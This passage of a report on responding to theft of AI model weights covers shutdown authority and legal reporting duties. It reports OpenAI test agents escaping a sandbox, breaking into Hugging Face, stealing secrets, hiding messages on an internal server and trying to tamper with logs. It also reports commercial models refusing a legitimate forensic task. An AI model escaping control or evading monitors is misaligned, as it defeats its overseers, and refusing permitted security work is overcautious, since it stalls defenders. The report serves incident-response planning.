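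Staff should also assume that the intruder can read the company's email and chat. Before any incident, the team should set up phones and accounts that don't depend on the company's login system. If the thief may be an insider, few people should know about the investigation, and the suspect's close colleagues should be excluded at first. The team should copy the suspect's records and close their access before interviewing them. Google interviewed Ding first, and he downloaded the stolen files afterwards.

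AI tools can help summarise large amounts of evidence, but the Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may target the tools too, and suggests running them in isolation. An AI developer has extra reason to be careful, because its usual assistant may run on the servers under investigation, where an intruder could read the investigators' questions.

### One invented night, hour by hour

Suppose an intruder has stolen the password of jlee, an engineer who is on holiday, and taken over a research machine. From there they read a 1 TB model, part by part, from a storage server they don't control. The egress cap limits them to 1,000 GB a day.

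| Time | What happens | Data lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | Copying begins | 0 |
| 00:00 | Unusual reads, unusual traffic and a missing approval together set off an alarm | 83 GB |
| 00:10 | The analyst finds that jlee's account has read 19 parts of the model | 90 GB |
| 00:20 | The cable counter confirms the outflow, and the analyst declares an incident | 97 GB |
| 00:30 | The commander doesn't answer, so the deputy approves cutting the cluster's traffic | 104 GB |
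| 00:40 | The cut takes effect, and staff disable jlee's account | 111 GB |
| 01:00 | Staff copy the research machine's memory | 111 GB |
| 02:00 | Log checks show that the intruder became administrator at 21:55 | 111 GB |
| 03:00 | The storage log shows 24 parts read, or 115 GB, close to the amount sent | 111 GB |
| 04:00 | A wider search finds a backup account with a login from the intruder's address, and staff disable it | 111 GB |
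| 06:00 | The deputy hands over to the commander with a page of what the team does and doesn't know | 111 GB |

The thief has 11% of the model, compared with 44% in the earlier example, where the response took ten and a half hours. Raising the alarm sooner saves six hours. Faster triage, a deputy with authority and a tested switch save another 1 hour 50 minutes, which keeps about 76 GB from leaving. The times are invented, but they show why a response plan can't make up for poor detection.

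The check at 03:00 matters because a thief who compressed the model to a tenth of its size would have needed only 2.4 hours and finished at 00:24, sixteen minutes before the cut. But they would first have had to read nearly all 208 parts. The storage server logged reads of only 24, and the intruder never controlled that server, so the team has good reason to think most of the model is still safe.

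Responders still have work to do after the data stops leaving. If the team had restored the connection at 01:00, the intruder could have logged back in through the backup account and continued. Customers noticed nothing all night because the inference servers had a separate connection, but researchers' jobs failed when they tried to fetch outside data.

The thief can't run 11% of a model as it is, since every layer needs the ones before it. But they now need only the remaining 89%, so the developer should guard that version more closely. Transforming the remaining weights, the imperfect defence that Brown and colleagues tested, might also help.

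### Returning to normal

Recovery begins with removing every way the attacker could get back in. According to Nelson and colleagues, recovery includes rebuilding machines, restoring clean backups and changing passwords. They say that after a highly skilled attack whose full extent is unknown, the developer may even need to replace the hardware. Replacing a GPU cluster would be extremely expensive, so a developer should decide in advance how much doubt it will accept about whether its hardware is safe.

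Teams need to check backups before using them, because the intruder may already have had access when the backups were made. Teams also need to check whether the intruder changed the weights, which they can do by comparing each file's hash with a signed hash from before the break-in. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced guidance on such signatures alongside the incident response framework.

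Reopening connections gradually is safer. In the invented case, the team might allow traffic to a few approved addresses on the third day and restore the rest a week later, with a lower egress cap and closer monitoring throughout. The plan should state the conditions for the commander to declare the incident over, for instance that every copy on the map has a verified hash and every exposed key has been replaced.

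Nelson and colleagues recommend a written report on the incident, the actions the team took and the lessons learned. The Coalition for Secure AI advises reviewing the incident within one to two weeks of resolving it, without looking for someone to blame. Staff who fear punishment may not mention a shared password or a forgotten copy of the model on a laptop, which another thief could use.

### When the weights are already out

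Containment may come too late. The best-known precedents are two public leaks, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and of a Mistral model known as miqu in early 2024. RAND cites a press report that Mistral's chief executive confirmed the miqu leak. Neither case shows how a company should respond to a secret theft by a state, which may never publish its copy.

If the weights appear online, the developer can ask websites to remove them. This makes the model harder for casual users to find and may discourage companies from building on it. It doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and a request may confirm that the weights are genuine. The developer should still decide quickly, because anyone who downloads the file can share it. If a thief keeps the copy private, there is nothing to take down, but the developer's own copies are still worth protecting because other thieves may want them.

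Investigators first compare the suspected copy's hash with the original's. If the hashes differ, they can compare the weights, because light retraining usually changes most of them only slightly. A forensic watermark would also help if the developer added one before the theft. If the suspected copy is available only through someone else's website, investigators have to compare its answers with the original's. This is much weaker evidence, because a model distilled from the original may give similar answers.

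Warning other developers is partly in a developer's own interest. Nelson and colleagues note that the same attacks often hit several organisations at once, and that sharing ways to detect them makes them harder to carry out. The most useful warning would describe how the thief got in and what traces they left. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes such exchanges from formal reports to a government authority, which may have legal deadlines.

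Finally, the developer has to reassess how dangerous the model is. Its earlier assessment probably assumed that filters would block harmful requests and that staff could ban abusive customers, but neither applies to a stolen copy. The team should therefore consider what the model can do after someone has removed its safety training, using any test results from before the developer added safeguards.

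The thief may not be able to use the weights immediately, because they also need computing power and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and says a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Investigators should find out whether the thief also took the source code, because that affects how soon the copy will work.

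How the developer uses that time depends on the model's abilities. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could run its own copy on widely used programs and report any flaws to the programs' makers, so they can fix them before the thief exploits them.

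## Who may order a shutdown

In the invented example, a deputy approved cutting off the research cluster's traffic ten minutes after the analyst declared an incident. The decision could easily have taken hours. A shutdown costs money immediately, and the suspected theft may be a false alarm, so people hesitate unless the plan already specifies who may shut down which systems.

### Why decisions take so long

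Staff usually have little evidence at first, and they tend to keep investigating until they feel sure. Their tools can also slow them down. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI models to analyse its logs after the July 2026 break-in. It first tried commercial models, which blocked the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to an open-weight model on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

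Ordering a shutdown is also risky for the person who does it. An analyst who wrongly stops a service has to explain the mistake, but if the analyst waits and a thief copies the weights, the developer may never find out. The developer can reduce this pressure to wait by promising not to punish anyone for a mistaken shutdown made in good faith.

The decision takes longer still if only an executive can approve a shutdown and that executive is asleep, or if several people can each veto it. Suppose four managers must all agree, and each would independently approve a justified shutdown 80% of the time. All four would approve it only 41% of the time. If it takes 20 minutes to reach and persuade each manager in turn, a transfer running at 1,000 GB a day moves another 56 GB in those 80 minutes.

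If any one of the four managers could order the shutdown alone, a justified shutdown would go ahead 99.8% of the time, but mistaken shutdowns would also become more common. If each manager would approve an unjustified shutdown 5% of the time, there is a 19% chance that at least one would approve it, while all four would almost never do so. These figures assume that the managers decide independently, which people on the same call rarely do. Still, a developer can undo a mistaken shutdown but not a completed theft, so it makes sense to let one person stop a system and require two to restart it.

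### Severity levels and time limits

A severity level is a rating that determines whom to call and what staff may do before anyone answers. Each level needs a written trigger that the person on duty can check. "Serious compromise" is a poor trigger because two analysts can disagree about it at three in the morning. A developer might use levels like these for weight theft:

| Level | Trigger | What on-call staff may do without asking | If the question is still open |
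|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One automatic signal, such as an unusual read | Nothing beyond the daily review | Stays at level 4 |
| 3 | Two automatic signals agree, or one account sets off five level-4 alarms in a day | Suspend the account and lower the egress cap | Level 2 after an hour |
| 2 | An analyst can't explain a read of the weights, or an intruder controls a machine that can reach them | Isolate the machine and withhold decryption keys | Level 1 after 30 minutes |
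| 1 | Someone has read the weights without good reason, and unexplained data is leaving | Cut the cluster's outgoing traffic | Staff may stop the public service if the commander hasn't answered within 15 minutes |

The time limits escalate a case even if nobody has decided that it is serious. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after the July attack, for alarms from software that monitors its models' reasoning. The most severe alarms page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment themselves. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page. However, this rule applies to experiments, which are much less disruptive to interrupt than a public service.

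Level 3 has a second trigger because a series of minor alarms can add up to a serious one. Rob T. Lee, writing for the cybersecurity training organisation SANS, notes that the early probes of Hugging Face each fell below the threshold for escalation. A post-mortem that Lee co-wrote on the attack recommends assigning named human owners to AI agents and authorising shutdowns in advance.

### One incident commander

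The incident commander is the one person who directs the response to an incident. The role comes from firefighting, where crews from different stations need to know whose orders to follow. The commander doesn't have to be the most senior person or the best engineer. They shouldn't be repairing machines, because someone absorbed in one fault can easily miss the next.

An executive who disagrees with the commander may replace them openly, but should not give separate orders to the staff. Otherwise one engineer may reconnect a cluster for an important customer while another disconnects it. Each handover also needs a stated time, so that everyone knows who is in charge.

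The commander's authority needs a limit that is easy to apply. A company whose public service earns $5 million an hour might let the commander stop it for up to 12 hours, at a cost of up to $60 million, and reserve longer stoppages for executives. The executives then have half a day to decide whether to extend the shutdown, without the theft continuing in the meantime.

### When stopping is worth the cost

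A developer can compare the cost of a shutdown with the loss that it is likely to prevent:

`contain now if p × Δ × L > C`

Here p is the chance that the theft is real, and Δ is how much waiting raises the chance that the thief gets the whole model. L is the loss if that happens, and C is the loss from stopping. If Δ covers an hour's delay, C has to cover the stoppage that would replace that hour of waiting.

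Suppose an alarm has a 2% chance of being real, and waiting an hour to investigate would raise the thief's chance of finishing by 10 percentage points. Losing the model would cost $5 billion, and stopping the service costs $5 million an hour:

`0.02 × 0.10 × $5 billion = $10 million`

The shutdown's expected saving is twice its cost, even though 98% of such shutdowns will prove unnecessary. The next table shows the expected saving for different values of p and L, with Δ held at 10%. The team should stop the service wherever the expected saving exceeds $5 million.

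| Chance the theft is real | L = $500 million | L = $5 billion | L = $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 2% | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

Δ, the added chance that the theft finishes because of an hour's delay, depends on how long the theft takes. It is 10% if the theft will finish within the next ten hours, with each hour equally likely. If an egress cap or output check stretches that period to 200 days, Δ falls to about 0.02% and the expected saving in the 2% case falls to $21,000, so the team can investigate first.

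Nobody can estimate p accurately at night, so it helps to calculate beforehand the lowest p that justifies a shutdown. This is C ÷ (Δ × L), or 1% in this case. The analyst then only has to judge whether more than 1% of alarms of that kind are real. In the earlier example of combined signals, about one in 81,000 alarms for a single unusual read was real, so acting on such an alarm is worth about $6,200, which may justify suspending an account for an hour. Adding unusual traffic raises the figure to about $560,000, which might justify isolating a machine. If an approval is also missing, one in 11 alarms is real and acting is worth about $45 million, more than enough to justify stopping the service.

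If the service takes two more hours to restart, the shutdown costs $15 million and is no longer worthwhile at a p of 2%. A developer that can restart quickly can therefore justify a shutdown on weaker evidence.

The rule has two main weaknesses. Small changes in the guesses can reverse the decision. For example, an analyst who puts p at 0.5% instead of 2% would keep the service running. The rule also counts only complete thefts, although a thief who has part of the model needs less time to take the rest. Following it therefore leads to slightly too few shutdowns.

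### Who bears the loss

The value of L depends on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million in sales, and attacks using the stolen model would cost the public another $4.5 billion. If the developer counts only its own losses, it expects a $5 million shutdown to save it only $1 million. It would therefore wait until theft was 10% likely, whereas counting everyone's losses would justify a shutdown at 1%.

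The July attack shows that outsiders can be harmed, although it involved no weights. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that OpenAI's models harmed an uninvolved third party before they had finished internal testing. Hugging Face had no say in whether those tests continued, yet according to Lee it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure afterwards.

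A developer's board could require staff to use the larger figure for L, or a government could make the company liable for public harm, which would bring the two figures closer together. But public harm is much harder to estimate than lost sales, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to choose a low number. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, a fixed trigger is probably safer than a calculation made during the incident.

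Outsiders also bear part of C. If hospitals or emergency services use the model, stopping it could hurt people who have nothing to do with the theft. A plan can reduce that harm by keeping an older, less sensitive model ready as a replacement.

### False alarms, abuse and provoked shutdowns

Even with a good alarm, most shutdowns will be needless. The three-signal alarm in the earlier example produces about seven false alarms a year. If each stops the service for an hour, together they cost about $37 million. The alarm catches 73% of attempted thefts. If there is one attempt a year, acting an hour sooner saves an expected $365 million a year. If there is one every ten years, the saving falls to about $37 million a year, which only just covers the cost of the false alarms. A developer that expects few attempts should therefore rely more on cheaper actions, such as cutting a research cluster's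 traffic while keeping customers connected.

An employee with the power to halt a service could abuse that power, perhaps as a protest or to delay a colleague's project. Recording every shutdown in a log the employee can't alter, and reviewing it the next day, should discourage this. For the most expensive actions, the plan could require two on-call people to agree. This adds a few minutes' delay, which matters less if both are already awake and on duty.

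An attacker might set off alarms on purpose. A rival who could cause a one-hour stoppage every week would cost the developer $260 million a year. Staff might also start to ignore the alarm after repeated false ones, making a real theft easier. But setting off an alarm about reads of the weights usually requires access to an account or machine inside the network, so a deliberately triggered alarm can still reveal a real intruder. Alarms that can be triggered from outside, for instance by a flood of requests, should lead only to cheap and narrow actions.

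An intruder who controls the monitoring system may be able to trigger false alarms or silence real ones. On 19 July, the agents inside OpenAI's research systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An expensive shutdown should therefore be based on signals from separate systems, such as the storage log and the counters on the network cables.

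The thief may be one of the people with authority over the response. If four people each have a veto over a shutdown, a thief among them can block it. If any one of them can order a shutdown, the thief can't block it alone but could still approve an early restart. The two people who approve a restart should therefore come from different departments, and nobody should be able to lower the severity of a case that involves their own account. Staff also need someone other than the commander to report to, such as a named board member, in case the commander is the suspect. In July, the intruders were OpenAI's own models, so a developer that sorts alarms with AI should not use a model to judge whether an alarm about its own copies is serious.

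### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is a useful test of whether clearer authority would save time, because both companies published detailed accounts. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. They broke out through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with approved software packages, and used leaked credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face. The times are in UTC:

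| Date in 2026 | What staff or their software noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI alarm reveals agents probing the research network | On-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI takes the server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
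| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, whose AI-assisted monitoring flags the intrusion | Hugging Face's security team cuts network access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool flags unusual account activity around Artifactory | OpenAI investigates |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its own agents | OpenAI blocks the test completely and denies outgoing traffic to the research containers where agents run |
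| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

OpenAI found the connection almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some leaked credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Willison dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, but OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July. At that point OpenAI was asking, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data.

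In hindsight, the decision on 27 June to let the run continue looks like the most damaging one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The responders had already connected that day's alarm to agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network when they made the decision. More authority would probably not have changed it, but a written rule requiring a pause whenever an agent got around a network barrier might have. OpenAI's account also does not make clear whether the on-call staff, who "advised" against stopping, could have ordered a stop themselves.

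Their knowledge also didn't reach the right people. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the message board or its significance when they repaired Artifactory on 5 and 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet just after midnight. Restarting needs as much care as stopping, and OpenAI's new procedure will also specify who may approve a restart.

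At Hugging Face, the first confirmed leak of production data came at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and the agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, about 58 hours later. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) attributes the delay to alarms that stayed at too low a severity and that nobody connected in time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that severe alarms page someone within minutes on any day of the week. Neither company has named the person who ordered its shutdown. Hugging Face was still able to collect evidence while stopping the attack. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the team recovered some of the agents' logs while intervening and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

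The best evidence on decision time comes from 19 July, when five hours and 34 minutes passed between OpenAI's alarm and the first shutdown. In that time, agents stole the secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Under the new 30-minute rule, OpenAI would have paused the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But responders connected the alarm to ExploitGym only later, so they may not have known at 12:33 what to pause. OpenAI doesn't separate the time spent investigating from the time spent getting approval, so readers can't tell how much time clearer authority would have saved.

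OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, earlier detection would have saved far more time than a faster decision on 19 July. However, the company was assessing its own system and already knew what to look for.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved, on behalf of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the accounts of the June decision and the response on 19 and 20 July come from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. In a summary under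 the same title as the METR investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs to get away with cheating. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it found changed the logs its monitors saw.

Nobody stole model weights in this attack. The shutdown took more than five hours, even though stopping an internal test is far less disruptive than stopping a public service. At 1,000 GB a day, a thief would have taken another 232 GB in that time, or 23% of a 1 TB model. Shutting down a public service could easily take longer, although staff might move faster if they knew that weights were being stolen.

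OpenAI's shutdown was also incomplete at first, because a developer can only stop the copies of a model it knows about. By 23 July, staff had locked down the weights and reported that all work with the model family had stopped. They later found one more checkpoint from the family, which had been handling little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In an older example from stock trading, the firm Knight Capital took too long to stop a faulty system. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight began installing new software in stages on its eight order-routing servers on 27 July 2012 but missed one of them. On 1 August, while processing 212 customer orders, old code on that server sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460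 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no written procedures to guide its technical staff through a serious incident. They tried to find the fault while the trading system kept placing orders.

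One of their attempted repairs made things worse. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too. Removing it faster would only have increased the loss sooner. On-call staff at an AI developer should therefore have standing permission to disconnect a system, but they should get the commander's approval before changing software on one that is still running.

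## Who outside the company must be told, and when

A developer that concludes a thief has probably copied its weights may have no duty to tell any US state government. The three state laws on frontier AI cover stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The EU's code for AI developers and the US rule for listed companies don't require an injury, but each binds only some developers.

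### The rules side by side

California passed *SB 53* (2025), New York passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and define "critical safety incident" the same way.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its own reporting rule for publicly traded companies in 2023.

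| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | Not specified | Without undue delay | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, including exfiltrated weights | On becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2–15 days, and 5 for exfiltrated weights | Same as above | None of its own | Published July 2025 |
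| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
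| SEC rule | A material cybersecurity incident | When the company decides it is material | 4 business days | The public, through a Form 8-K | No fixed sum | December 2023 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour report can go to the police or another suitable authority. After the first report, the EU code calls for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025).

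The state fines are small compared with the money at stake. The service in the earlier shutdown example, which earns $5 million an hour, would earn back California's maximum fine in 12 minutes. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face these fines, although smaller ones must report too.

Congress may still change the state rules. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of 2 December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A House bill from July, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on incident reporting. A November outline would instead let stricter state laws stand, though nobody has released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The administration has also tried to override state AI laws by executive order,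 but none of its actions is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A developer should plan for the state deadlines to take effect in January.

### One theft under every rule

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer finds that 1 TB of data, about the size of its best model, has left its network without explanation. Someone has probably copied the weights, but nobody has been hurt.

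| Rule | Must the developer report? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No | The copying hasn't caused death or injury |
| EU AI Act alone | Probably not | A serious incident needs a harmful outcome |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the developer signed it | It names exfiltrated weights |
| SEC rule | Yes, if the developer is listed and the theft is material | It doesn't require an injury |

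The state laws require developers to report exfiltration only if it "results in death or bodily injury". By then, the thief may have had a copy of the model for months. The developer would also have to learn that its model contributed to the harm, which is hard when the copy runs on someone else's hardware.

The 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk to life. A theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone, so the rule probably doesn't apply before then. A developer that believes the thief is about to use the model in an attack may therefore have no duty under these laws to warn anyone.

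The definition also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than $1 billion in lost property, including intangible property and so, arguably, stolen weights. But a person copying the weights doesn't qualify, because the model itself must do something, such as carry out a cyberattack without human supervision or evade its developer's control. The laws also exclude any fall in the company's share value.

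The answer could be different if an AI agent copied the weights. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the incident is reportable even if it causes no injury, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted that even the July attack on Hugging Face met all these conditions. They argue that model theft should be reportable whether or not it causes harm.

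New York's rule was originally broader. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to model weights among the incidents the first version covered. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a model that could help someone build a weapon would probably have met that test. The governor signed this version on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act uses California's definition, but it also lets the new state office consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could perhaps restore some of the original coverage without another vote.

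A developer can also create a duty to report through its own promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework promises to tell the authorities about any theft of weights, breaking that promise could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the promise out. The law also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that keeps a theft secret should be careful about claiming in public that its models are secure.

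California's whistleblower rules use a wider definition that also covers exfiltration causing property loss. That definition helps determine which employees the rules protect, but it doesn't require the company to report.

According to a recital of the EU AI Act, the duty to report arises when a model's development or use causes a serious incident. For high-risk AI systems, according to Freshfields, an incident counts as serious only if it leads to one of four harmful outcomes, such as a death. Copying a file isn't obviously one of those outcomes.

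The Code of Practice goes further by naming the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Its wording doesn't quite fit ordinary theft, because it refers to breaches resulting from the model's involvement, and a human thief doesn't need the model to do anything. But it mentions both exfiltration and self-exfiltration, so a careful signatory should report either. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't follow the Code can show in other ways that it complies with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

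A publicly traded developer must disclose the theft in an SEC filing if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, but a privately held developer has no such duty. The theft would almost certainly meet that test at a company whose main asset is one model. This is less clear for a much larger technology company that earns most of its money elsewhere. The company must decide whether the theft meets the test without unreasonable delay and, if it does, file within four business days of that decision. The filing can leave out technical details that would hamper the company's response, and the US Attorney General can postpone it if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

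If the thief also took customers' personal data, privacy laws add deadlines, such as the 72-hour limit in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

### What "becoming aware" means

California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident, but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. In New York, the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only a "determination" that an incident had occurred. A company decides when to make a determination, so it could have delayed the deadline by keeping its investigation open. The final text, in New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), also starts the 72 hours when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

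None of the laws defines reasonable belief as a percentage. In the earlier example, alarms that needed three signals to agree were real one time in eleven, which probably isn't enough for reasonable belief. The evidence becomes much stronger once an analyst has looked for innocent explanations and compared the reads with the traffic on the outgoing cables. On the invented night, this happened at 00:20. If copying alone were reportable, New York's 72 hours would probably run from then, not from the end of the investigation weeks later.

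The state laws also don't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders of its incident response didn't. A developer should assume that the reporting period starts when the analyst on duty learns of an incident, even if no executive knows yet.

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems but not the reporting duty for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules are still a useful precedent. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, their deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and it may send an incomplete first report and add to it later. Under the Code of Practice, a reasonable suspicion about the model's role is also enough,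 so a signatory shouldn't wait for proof before reporting.

An unreliable log makes the judgement harder. Suppose traffic counts show that 900 GB of unexplained data has left, and the storage log fails its integrity check. The developer can't prove that anyone read the weights, but the traffic count is still good evidence that something left. The failed check arguably strengthens the suspicion, because an intruder has a reason to destroy those log entries. The developer should report how much data left, which records it can't trust and when it expects to know more. If the log fails its check but the traffic looks normal, a crash is a more likely explanation, and the developer probably doesn't yet have a reasonable belief.

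A duty based on belief also means that a developer that logs little will rarely learn enough to have to report. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company must report only what an assessment finds, and no law sets a minimum standard, the company has a reason to do fewer or worse assessments. The same reasoning supports a minimum standard for logs of access to weights.

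Tamper-evident logs can also settle disputes about when a reporting period began. If the log includes alarms and staff decisions, and outside witnesses hold its root hashes, a company can't later change the recorded date of discovery from Monday to Friday without being detected. A company that reported on time can use the same log to show that it did.

### Telling people voluntarily

The legal deadlines are too long to help stop a fast theft. The 1 TB theft in the earlier example takes 24 hours, while the EU code allows five days for the first report. Voluntary calls can start within minutes, and different recipients can help in different ways:

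- The cloud provider that hosts the receiving machine may be able to freeze the thief's account and preserve the copy as evidence. This is the outside call most likely to save the weights, so it belongs in the containment plan. It won't work if the thief owns the machine or rents it from a company that ignores such requests.
- The FBI can obtain records and search warrants through the courts. In Linwei Ding's case, its agents searched his home eight days after Google discovered his earlier uploads.
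- National AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can advise their governments on what a thief could do with the model. They can't arrest anyone or seize a server.
- Rival developers can check their own networks for the same intruder. They don't need the name of the stolen model or the amount taken.

Companies may hesitate to share such details because of the legal risk. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk by limiting liability for companies that share certain information about cyber threats. Congress passed it with an expiry date, and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a House draft would extend it through fiscal 2035. When writing its plan, a developer should check whether the law is still in force, to avoid having to research this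 during an incident.

A report sent to a state office may not reach the people who could act on it. All three states allow the office to pass reports on, including to federal agencies, but none requires it. Arnold and Llerena warn that information is much less useful if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. They expect the federal government to lead whenever national security is at stake, so it makes sense to call the FBI directly as well.

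### Early notice or waiting

Early notice gives other people time to prepare before the thief uses the model. If the model is good at hacking, a government can urge hospitals and power companies to update their software. Police are also more likely to find useful records if they are told early, because many companies delete their traffic logs after a few weeks or months.

A public announcement can alert the thief, which justifies delaying it while the thief still has access. Once the response team has cut the connection, the thief will probably know they have been detected anyway. The risk of alerting the thief is a weaker reason to delay a confidential call to the government, and all three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Government files can still leak, so the first notice shouldn't describe the developer's defences in detail.

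Lawyers may also worry that a report will be used against the company. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop customers or shareholders from suing. Arnold and Llerena concede that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. They propose making reporting compulsory to remove this disadvantage. Until that happens, companies that report voluntarily will still face it, though a company that hides a theft may face tougher questions if the news comes out later.

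Early reports are often wrong. A team may report that a tenth of the model was stolen, then discover that the thief took the whole model in compressed form. Such mistakes are easy to correct in a confidential report, because all three state laws allow amendments. The first report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. California and New York also require companies to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Mistakes in public announcements are harder to correct. If a listed company announces a theft that didn't happen, a correction won't compensate investors who have already sold their shares.

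Reporting can also distract the people who are trying to stop the theft. Arnold and Llerena suggest that, where this is a danger, laws should require only a simple notice at first and a full report afterwards. A developer can also reduce the burden by assigning reporting to a lawyer with draft messages ready, so the incident commander only has to confirm the facts.

There is a strong case for telling a few organizations early, but a much weaker one for telling the public. A reasonable schedule would have the company call the receiving cloud provider during containment, the FBI the same night, and the AI institutes and rival developers within a day or two. A public statement can wait until the intruder is out, unless the SEC's deadline comes first.

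### The OpenAI forum and the Medicare portal

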